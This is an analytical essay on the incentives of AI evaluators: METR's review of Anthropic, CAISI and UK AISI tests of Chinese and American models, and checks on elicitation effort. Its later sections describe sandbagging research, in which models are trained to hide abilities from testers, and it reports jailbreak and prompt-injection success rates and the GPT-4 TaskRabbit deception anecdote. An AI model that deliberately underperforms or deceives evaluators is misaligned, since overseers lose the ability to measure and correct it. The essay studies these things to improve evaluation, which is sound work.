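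Readers still can't see most of what persuaded METR to settle on two or, according to Cotra, its reasons for believing that AI is the main cause. The benchmark analysis they can see allows for anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

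This defence is a reasonable ground for keeping some of the material from the public, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could worsen the danger METR was studying. But it doesn't explain why a government institute or a second evaluator shouldn't read the full version in confidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), urges Congress to subpoena it. Anthropic could also promise to publish the redacted parts once they are too old to help a competitor.

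Anthropic also limited the study by dropping, partway through, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But the answer could easily embarrass a company that calls for caution.

### METR's reasons to go easy on Anthropic

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. It therefore avoids the most obvious problem in Gujarat, where the factories paid the auditors, but other kinds of dependence remain.

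METR's most important incentive is to keep its access to companies. It can't study unreleased models or internal data unless a company agrees, and it admitted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic could decline individual requests during this study, although METR got more access than it had expected.

Companies also give METR free tokens, which are credits for using their models. METR used most of the tokens from Anthropic for data analysis in this project. But METR discloses on its website that it uses tokens from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so falling out with a company could make its other work more expensive. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It is debatable whether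 free tokens and access amount to dependence, and knowing what they are worth would help.

The prospect of a job at Anthropic could also influence a review. One member of the METR team had discussed a role there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Evaluators and AI companies want people with the same skills, so an evaluator might hope to work at Anthropic one day. Someone with that hope has more reason to please the company than someone who has declined an offer, and the conflict is hard to detect because it leaves no record.

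Anthropic also influenced who did the evaluating. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as a suitable outside evaluator in a September essay that called for slower AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be independent of its shareholders, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. A review requested by the trust would have been a little closer to Gujarat's system of assigned auditors.

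In its May review, METR found serious faults in Anthropic's evidence but still endorsed the conclusion, which would look suspicious to someone who already believed METR was too lenient. But METR named the outside evidence that had persuaded it, and anyone can check whether Opus 4.6 automated a field of research. The November reviews are harder to reconcile with leniency, because they contradicted the impression given by Anthropic's public report and appeared while the company was preparing to go public.

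The finding may have appealed to investors, because a company that is improving its product twice as fast as before sounds like a good investment. But it was awkward for Anthropic's reputation for caution, so we can't be sure which answer the company would have preferred.

### METR's reasons to find something alarming

METR depends on donations, so it may benefit from alarming results that attract donors and readers. A finding that progress had sped up by 10% would have drawn far less interest than a finding that its pace had doubled. Cotra called the November assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz took it as support for the view that AI might largely take over its own development within a year, and that this would likely lead to human extinction.

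The people who choose to work at an evaluator may bias its findings more than its donors do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, many of them at AISI, makes this argument about research on whether AI models scheme against their users. The paper compares that research to the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when enthusiastic researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and had no clear theory of what would count as language. Summerfield and colleagues warn that much of the work on scheming now comes from a small, close-knit group that already expects AI to be dangerous, so its members may interpret ambiguous behaviour as a threat and fail to challenge one another.

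One example Summerfield and colleagues give involves METR's predecessor, which tested GPT-4 in 2023. The story spread that the model had tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle designed to keep out bots. They point out that a human researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit.

The November assessment avoids some of these faults. It measures a trend over many models instead of describing a striking episode, and METR gave little weight to the claim of twelvefold productivity, which would have made the best anecdote. The team also published the analyses that weaken its conclusion. The warning about like-minded researchers still applies, because METR's overall figure depends on judgement as well as benchmarks. Given a range of 1.1 to 2.9, people who expect AI to accelerate might find 2 more plausible than 1.4.

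Yet according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The team's surprise makes it less likely that their prior beliefs produced the finding. The prospect of donations and publicity could still have influenced it, since a dramatic result would attract both whether or not anyone had predicted it.

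### The argument about funding and personal ties

Some critics think these details matter less than evaluators' financial and personal ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces connections among AI companies, charities and the dozen organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which includes METR. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator.

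Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies. He expects some to reply that individual donors have given their shares to charity or employees have sold theirs. He considers this beside the point because his concern is whether the public can trust the arrangement as a whole.

Bak-Coleman uses METR's own standard against it. METR's conflict-of-interest policy tells staff to write down any conflicts, imagine publishing them in full, and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR applied this kind of scrutiny to the job offer. The passage Bak-Coleman quotes covers conflicts of the staff who work on an assessment, but he extends the question to METR's funders and its place in a small professional community. Disclosing one person's job offer doesn't address those concerns.

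His essay is strongest as an argument about public confidence. He doesn't identify a finding that these ties distorted, or say whether they would make METR too alarmed or too lenient. Money from people who invest in AI might encourage leniency, but the same donors can also fear AI, which might encourage alarm.

In a much harsher accusation on social media, Bass (2026) alleges that METR's funders depend on a foundation with more than $7 billion in Anthropic shares, and he describes METR as being on Anthropic's payroll. METR says it accepts no compensation from AI companies, which contradicts the payroll claim taken literally. If the claim about the foundation is right, METR's donors would still have a stake in Anthropic's success. But Bass argues both that METR's finances prevent it from harming Anthropic and that it profits from spreading alarm about AI. Either a reassuring report or a frightening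 one would fit that theory, so METR's findings can't be used to test it.

METR's defence against such charges is mostly its disclosure. Readers know about the tokens, the job offer, the redactions, the cancelled check and the disagreement within the team because METR told them. METR volunteered more than Gujarat's auditors or most drug companies did. Disclosure helps people see where to look for bias but doesn't let them measure it, and here much of what they would need to examine is missing.

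A second team could partly make up for that if it had different funders and read the same unredacted evidence. Anthropic already works with two other outside evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to more. It could give one of them all the evidence METR read and ask that team to record its own estimate before seeing METR's. A large difference between the estimates would show how much the answer of "about two" depends on who is judging. Close agreement would be less informative if the second team also relied on Anthropic for access, because both teams might then be biased in the same direction.

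## Government testing of Chinese and American models

Government institutes are an obvious choice for a second team, because they sell no AI models and don't depend on donors. But they answer to ministers and need AI companies' help to test unreleased models. The American institute also tests Chinese models that compete with American ones, so the US government has a stake in the results.

### Whom the institutes answer to

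CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Department of Commerce. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in June 2025 out of the former US AI Safety Institute. The government has since renamed it CAISSI. It is the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing, and it is also supposed to help keep America ahead in AI. This second role could give it an incentive to favor American models over foreign ones in its evaluations.

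CAISI may have little protection from political pressure. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in an August letter to the Commerce Department that CAISI had no leader.

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Britain has few leading AI developers apart from Google DeepMind, so its government has less reason than the US government to care whether an American or a Chinese model performs better.

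Neither institute needs permission to test an open-weight model, because anybody can download its weights. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the Chinese company Z.ai's model from a public website and ran it on their own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not have stopped the test or the report.

American companies keep the weights of their best models private. An institute can test the public versions without a company's help, but CAISI needed that help to measure the American models' abilities with some safeguards switched off. Whether an institute may publish results from an unreleased model against a company's wishes depends on their agreement. Even if the agreement allows publication, the company can refuse to share its next model. CAISI also has some power over the companies. In June, the government lifted its order against two Anthropic models only after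 CAISI had tested their safeguards.

### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and to look for security flaws and foreign influence in them. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and reported these main results:

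- The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and hacking it solved over 20% more tasks.
- One of the American models performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.
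- The same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's refusals). The American models responded to 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

In the press release, Lutnick called the study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said it was clear that "American AI dominates", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The benchmarks support the claim that DeepSeek was behind. They are weaker evidence that relying on foreign AI in general is dangerous, because CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's models.

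The government's interests also influenced what CAISI measured. To address the Action Plan's question about foreign influence, CAISI counted Chinese political narratives, and the release mentions no matching test for American ones. The count may still be accurate, but a study designed in Beijing would probably have counted something else. In the security tests, however, CAISI used DeepSeek's most secure model, the choice most favourable to DeepSeek.

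### An eight-month gap and how CAISI calculated it

CAISI's later reports are more restrained. In late 2025, it called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

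CAISI's estimate uses item response theory, a method from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, so the chance is 50% when the two are equal. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, so V4's odds on a given task were about a third of Opus 4.6's. The American model closest to V4 was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

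The size of the gap varied greatly from one test to another:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of three competitions) | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
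| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 roughly matched Opus 4.6 on mathematics and science but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the last three tests. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and the hacking puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only test of V4 in their area. Those two tests and PortBench therefore carried half the weight, although they were only three of the nine tests. If CAISI had weighted all nine equally, it would probably have found a shorter lag.

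CAISI's weighting is defensible, since three mathematics tests shouldn't count for more than one hacking test just because there are more of them. The last three tests are also worth taking seriously, because PortBench is private and outsiders have had little access to the ARC-AGI-2 questions, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its model on either. But V4's poor results on these tests could also mean that CAISI picked skills at which American models happen to be strong.

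CAISI reports that it committed to its benchmarks beforehand rather than choosing them based on the results. A dated list held by an outside registry would let readers check this. By July, CAISI had changed the set, dropping ARC-AGI-2 from its main results and adding a hacking test, ExploitBench.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a much smaller figure, putting the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. The Chinese government owns the newspaper and wants its country's models to look competitive. But CAISI's own data also shows a gap of that size on some tests. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 3 points on GPQA-Diamond and the three mathematics tests, where both models score near the top of the scale and there is little room for a difference. On the hacking puzzles, the gap was 39 points.

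### Weaker and more dangerous

Businesses have a reason to buy American models if Chinese ones are weak, and governments have a reason to restrict Chinese models if they are dangerous. CAISI's 2025 evaluation supported the view that Chinese models are both weak and dangerous, so critics can suspect that CAISI found what its government wanted.

Chinese state media make a broad version of this charge. Gao and Huang (2026), in *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, quote a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that regards published "security tests" of Chinese models as a typical way to create a "chilling effect", in which companies avoid the models without any formal ban. The article is mainly about think tanks, universities and security firms, not government institutes. It appeared in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper whose interest in the outcome is as clear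 as Lutnick's.

The most useful evidence in the article is a July post by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. He wrote that there was no need to ban open models, because agencies could issue "soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). The post shows that the motive critics suspect is not imaginary, but Ball no longer worked for the White House when he wrote it, and it doesn't show that CAISI followed such a plan.

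People who work with open models can raise a more technical objection to how CAISI compared safeguards. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI tested American models' safeguards with the companies' filters on, but it ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters their developers might add to their online services. CAISI warned that tests of those services might give different results. For a business choosing between two online services, the comparison could be unfair to the Chinese one.

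CAISI's setup makes sense, however, for a government worried about attackers, because an attacker who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters. The setup may even have made the Chinese models look safer than they are, because CAISI left in place the refusals that developers had trained into them, which a determined user can remove.

CAISI's best defence is that outsiders can check much of its work. It names its tests and describes its settings, and anyone with enough computing power can download the same Chinese models and run the public tests. But outsiders can't rerun PortBench or CAISI's private questions about weapons and hacking. Keeping questions private stops developers from training on them, but it also means readers have to trust CAISI.

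CAISI also appears to have tried to get good results from Chinese models, since it took two steps that an evaluator wanting low scores could have skipped. It ran the mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt. It also reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set up the models properly.

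Some of CAISI's findings were unhelpful to American companies. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, a reversal of the 2025 result. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, and the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. In the same report, CAISI also found weaknesses in the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop exploits when the request didn't sound malicious, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

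### Other estimates of the same models

Hacking tests help separate the two suspected motives because a high score makes a Chinese model look both more dangerous and more advanced. CAISI therefore can't exaggerate the danger without also making China look less far behind.

| Model and skill | CAISI's estimate | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months behind | About 2 months, from DeepSeek's own results |
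| GLM-5.2, overall | Similar to a model released 6 months earlier | On coding, Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 |
| GLM-5.2, hacking | Similar to a model released 4 months earlier | 4 to 7 months behind (AISI) |
| GLM-5.3, hacking | Strongest open-weight model | Strongest open-weight model, 6 to 7 months behind (Epoch AI) |

The US and UK governments nearly agree on how well GLM-5.2 can hack. CAISI found it similar to Opus 4.6, released in February. The UK AISI found the same on short hacking tasks, but on long simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

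Outside government, Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had reached the level of the best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier. If Barry counted from the model's release in August, that means January or February. CAISI had already placed the older and weaker GLM-5.2 at about February's level. This comparison gives no sign that CAISI underrates Chinese models' hacking ability. CAISI may rate it slightly higher than Epoch AI does, although the two use different tests and define the gap differently.

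Private testers also rank GLM-5.3 first among open models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular had never recorded a stronger performance from an open model, though GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 simulated attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), compares the model's ability to build exploits to that of Claude Mythos Preview. It also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's models. The researchers published the work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

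The U.S. House Homeland Security Committee drew a stronger conclusion from these findings. In a joint investigation with the select committee on China, it cited NIST's and Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 and concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Yet Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind. The committee has a better case on ExploitBench alone, where CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 was about as high as its July score for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only four months before GLM-5.3 came out.

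A year earlier, Lutnick had described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind". Chinese models had improved since then, but in both years politicians used the findings to argue against relying on Chinese AI. The bias is easier to see in what they said about the tests than in CAISI's measurements. CAISI's estimates of overall ability are harder to judge, because the competing figures come mostly from the Chinese developers, who have their own reasons to report a small gap.

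### AISI's reasons to please companies and to find danger

AISI's incentives are less tied to competition with China. It still depends on companies to share unreleased models voluntarily, and on serious findings to justify its budget. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Evidence about hacking and weapons fits the new name especially well.

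Several of AISI's publications go against the incentive to find danger. After testing Claude Mythos Preview, AISI declined to say that the model could attack well-defended systems. *Lessons from a Chimp*, many of whose authors worked at AISI, criticised weak evidence that AI models scheme against their users.

There is less evidence that AISI will publish findings companies dislike. In a July report, AISI and CAISI mentioned that four closed models already on public sale had completed a simulated takeover of a company network, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. That is uncomfortable for the companies selling them, but less so than it may seem, because the institutes tested American models with some safeguards switched off.

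AISI also found that open models were catching up. The gap in hacking shrank from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2. American companies that charge for access to better models might not welcome this finding, but it also makes AISI's work seem more urgent, so we can learn little from it about which incentive is stronger. A damaging report about an unreleased model, published over the objections of the company that had shared it, would be a better test, but none of these findings is of that kind.

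### The same models in several laboratories

Working with another country's institute makes it harder for one government to influence a result. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. On the undefended simulated network that AISI had used to test Claude Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

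The institutes also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model must build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41.

Lutnick again emphasised the American lead in a public post about the results. The report was more balanced. It described the tests as preliminary and acknowledged that Kimi K3 could take over small, weakly defended networks.

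Britain's involvement makes it less likely that CAISI skewed the result to suit the US government. But the two governments are close allies, and their joint report gives only one set of results, so readers can't tell whether the two laboratories would have got different numbers separately. Separate tests of the same models are better evidence of that, and Japan's AI Safety Institute has run some. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that when the institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, it at first got an average of 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 that the older GLM-5.2 had scored.

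The institute found in the records that GLM-5.3 had never submitted its work to the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. The harness had not properly passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Staff changed three settings at once, mainly to fix this, and the score rose to 8.34, higher than the 5.22 of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. They could not tell how much each change had contributed.

With the scores converted to percentages, the laboratories' results can be compared directly:

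| Model | Japan, first attempt | Japan, corrected | CAISI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 21.0% | 21.4% | None cited |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.8% | 52.1% | About 61% | About 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 32.6% | Not rerun | 38.1% | None cited |

After the correction, Japan and CAISI almost agree on GLM-5.2. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is even higher than Z.ai's own, but CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, while Japan allowed only one. This difference could explain the gap without any bias. CAISI may have scored Opus 4.8 higher partly because it had access to a version with some safeguards turned off. If so, cooperation from American companies can unintentionally make their models look stronger than they do in other laboratories' tests.

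Even identical limits can favour one side. On some tests, CAISI gives every model the same budget of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). In Japan's evaluation, GLM-5.3 used an average of 11.3 million tokens to reach the first level of success, more than the other two models. Yet this cost only $3.70, about half of what Opus 4.8 cost. A limit in dollars would have let the Chinese model work for longer.

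The error in Japan's first test made a Chinese model look harmless, and it could have happened without anyone wanting that result. CAISI seems to have avoided this mistake, since it used the developers' recommended settings for preserving a model's reasoning. Japan's institute found the error because GLM-5.3's score was implausible. The model had done worse than its predecessor, although others had already reported that it was good at hacking.

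On 2 October the institute had published a similar score for GLM-5.2 and concluded that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread only to a limited extent among open models. The same settings had probably lowered that score too, but it looked reasonable, so the institute did not rerun the test until GLM-5.3 produced an implausible result.

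## Checking how hard the evaluators tried

A low score can escape scrutiny if it looks reasonable, as Japan's first result for GLM-5.2 did. An evaluator who wants such a score can get one by writing a plain prompt, allowing few attempts and stopping early. Unlike many of Gujarat's auditors, this evaluator has not made up any numbers, so a second team that copies the test will get the same score.

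Reports often leave out details that readers need to spot a weak test. Meta's public finding on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons for its Llama 3.1 model was a single sentence: "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities." *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) points out that readers can't tell whether Meta tested a version that refuses dangerous requests. If it did, some of the model's failures may have been refusals, which anyone who downloads the model can train away. Academic papers have the same problem. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of papers that test language models, found that only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had switched the reasoning on.

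A low score doesn't reveal a motive, but outsiders can check the effort behind it if they have a baseline to compare it with.

### How the score changes with the budget

The easiest kind of effort to measure is the number of tokens a model may use on a task. AISI varied this limit in its simulated cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at 100 million. A relative gain of that size would take a model from completing 10 steps of a 32-step attack to completing about 16.

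An evaluator can plot the score against the token budget to show whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. This doesn't have to take more compute than the largest test, because the evaluator can run each task once at the full budget and record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. If the score was still rising, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

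McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by AISI, turn this into a rule. They compare the score at the full budget B with the score at half of it:

slope = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in budget would add at the current rate. They treat the curve as flat if the slope is below 1. For example, if a model scores 40% with 50 million tokens and 43% with 100 million, the slope is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10, so the test stopped too early. If the second score is 40.2%, the slope is about 0.7 and more tokens would probably add little.

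They applied the rule to up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain, in points | Still rising at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | A minority of models |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six models |
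| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some models |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| AISI's hacking puzzles | Not given | 50 million | Not given | All ten models |
| AISI's 32-step attack | Not given | 100 million | Not given | Three of five models |

A small gain can reflect a small increase in budget rather than a flat curve. TerminalBench scores rose by 1.3 points when the budget grew by about a third. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add roughly 9 points.

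A flat curve can also mislead. In the 32-step attack, the oldest model levelled off at a low score and the newest, a version of Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one. The older model may have reached the limit of its ability, but a fault in the harness can produce the same shape. GLM-5.3 would probably have scored badly in Japan's first test at any budget, because the harness was losing the model's earlier reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat weak gains as specific to their own setup, since other tools might change the result.

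A token cap affects long tasks most, because it cuts them off first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI still uses the lower cap in its regular comparisons, because without it models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do, so readers know the figures are for comparing models.

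A single long run is not very expensive. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The total cost grows because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. Success rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget, so repeating the gain from 10 million to 100 million tokens would take a budget of a billion.

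AISI has an interest in high scores, and it emphasises in its blog post that scores on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. But some evaluators already use more than 1 million, and compared with the largest of those budgets, the gains were only 1.3 and 0.3 points. AISI's researchers published these smaller gains themselves, along with the medical test on which extra tokens hardly helped.

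### Advice from the company that built the model

Tokens are wasted if the harness is poor, and the developer often knows best which harness suits its model. OpenAI's playbook, published on 29 May, gives different advice for three kinds of claim:

- To find out what a model can do, use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
- To compare models, keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and choose the harness or harnesses beforehand.
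- To test safeguards, use the strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question.

GPT-5.5 does better in long hacking exercises when the harness uses compaction, which condenses earlier work so the model doesn't lose track of it. A harness without compaction would make the model look weaker than it is. OpenAI calls avoidable errors of this kind measurement failures. It also wants reports to describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound.

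OpenAI also gives evaluators specific guidance on how to get the most out of its models. It asks them to run at least one test through Codex, its own coding agent, so that they don't rely only on a stripped-down setup. An outside team with a few weeks might never discover some of what the company learned while building the model.

But OpenAI also has an interest in the score. If it knew of a technique that would push a model over a capability threshold, it could leave that technique out of the guidance. Evaluators who followed the guidance would then report a low score in good faith, and OpenAI could cite it as independent evidence. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this, and its public advice mostly makes low scores harder to get. OpenAI also suggests Codex as an example of a shared harness for comparing several companies' models, which could favor its own models because they may be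 the best adapted to it.

Evaluators can guard against incomplete guidance from a developer by running both the developer's setup and one of their own, and publishing both scores. If their own setup scores higher, the guidance was incomplete, but they learn little if it scores lower, because both sides may have missed a better setup. The developer could also state in writing that it knows of no setup that scores higher. Later evidence could prove that statement false, so the developer has a reason to be careful about making it.

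### Testing the testers with a known answer

A curve can't show whether the evaluators overlooked a better method. To test for that, researchers can measure what a model can do, train it to perform badly except under a secret condition, and ask testers to recover the ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability.

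The recovery rate is the share of the hidden ability that the testers get back. Suppose a model's true score is 70, it scores 10 while hiding the ability, and the testers raise its score to 55. They have recovered 45 of the 60 hidden points, or 75%.

Guessing can inflate this figure. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25 out of 100. If a model scores 10 by avoiding the right answers and testers only get it to guess at random, its score rises to 25. They appear to have recovered 25% of the ability, although the model has shown no knowledge.

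In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared methods for recovering abilities they had hidden in language models. They hid the abilities in two ways, one designed to be harder to undo. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction and on programming tasks. On the questions, prompting recovered the ability from both kinds of model, while steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On the programming tasks, prompting failed with the more resistant models, but further training worked. The researchers concluded that evaluators should train the model further whenever they can.

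A later test of the same two kinds of model complicates that advice. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, report these scores, in per cent, for a base model and a version trained to follow instructions:

| Method | Standard hiding, base | Standard hiding, instruction-trained | Resistant hiding, base | Resistant hiding, instruction-trained |
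|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Starting the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Further training of the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adding random noise to the model | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Training selected components (the researchers' own method) | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

In the base model with standard hiding, worked examples did about twice as well as further training, but with resistant hiding, further training did better. The researchers trained on only a small number of demonstrations, and the results varied widely from run to run, so a team with more data might have done better. The researchers' own method was the most consistent, but they also designed the comparison.

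They also told ordinary models to do badly and gave them an incentive to do so. Giving models five worked examples raised one model's score on a general knowledge test by 46 points and lowered another's by 9. An evaluator who tries only one method could therefore miss most of an ability, even if that method worked well on the previous model.

The testers in these studies knew that each model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task more realistic. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) to hide abilities, and another team had to work out which ones. The project's researchers came from AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI.

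In 160 hours without permission to train the models, the testers classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they recommended for release was one of the two hiding abilities. With 80 more hours and permission to train, they got two right. Coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average.

Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both models that were hiding abilities, though the testers ran out of time to try it on the task where the second model was underperforming. But it also raised the scores of some honest models, by 10 points in one case, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. One honest model was a small public model that the other team had padded to look larger, so the testers expected more from it and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

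In the second model, the hidden ability was worth 13 points, but training on one example raised the score by 35, a recovery rate of about 270%. The training must have either taught the model something new or brought out an ability that the researchers had missed when they measured its "true" score. So even when researchers think they know a model's true score, it may be only a lower bound on the model's ability.

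### Whether hidden abilities resemble ordinary failures

These experiments are most informative about real evaluations if a deliberately hidden ability is about as hard to recover as one that evaluators overlook by accident. The 2024 study warns that the two may differ. A model that has learned to hide an ability still has the whole skill but uses it only under a single condition, which a little training can remove. Ordinary underperformance can have many causes at once, such as a missing tool, a confusing instruction and too few tokens, and one demonstration won't fix them all.

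*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, also warns that a model may do best with strategies that people wouldn't use. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training a model to imitate people could make it perform worse, and no demonstration would show what it had lost.

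Deliberate hiding can also be a harder problem than a poor prompt, because someone is trying to fool the testers, as Taylor and colleagues' first team was. Taylor and colleagues note that models trained directly to hide abilities may be harder to detect than models that start underperforming by accident, but that the hidden abilities may also be easier to recover.

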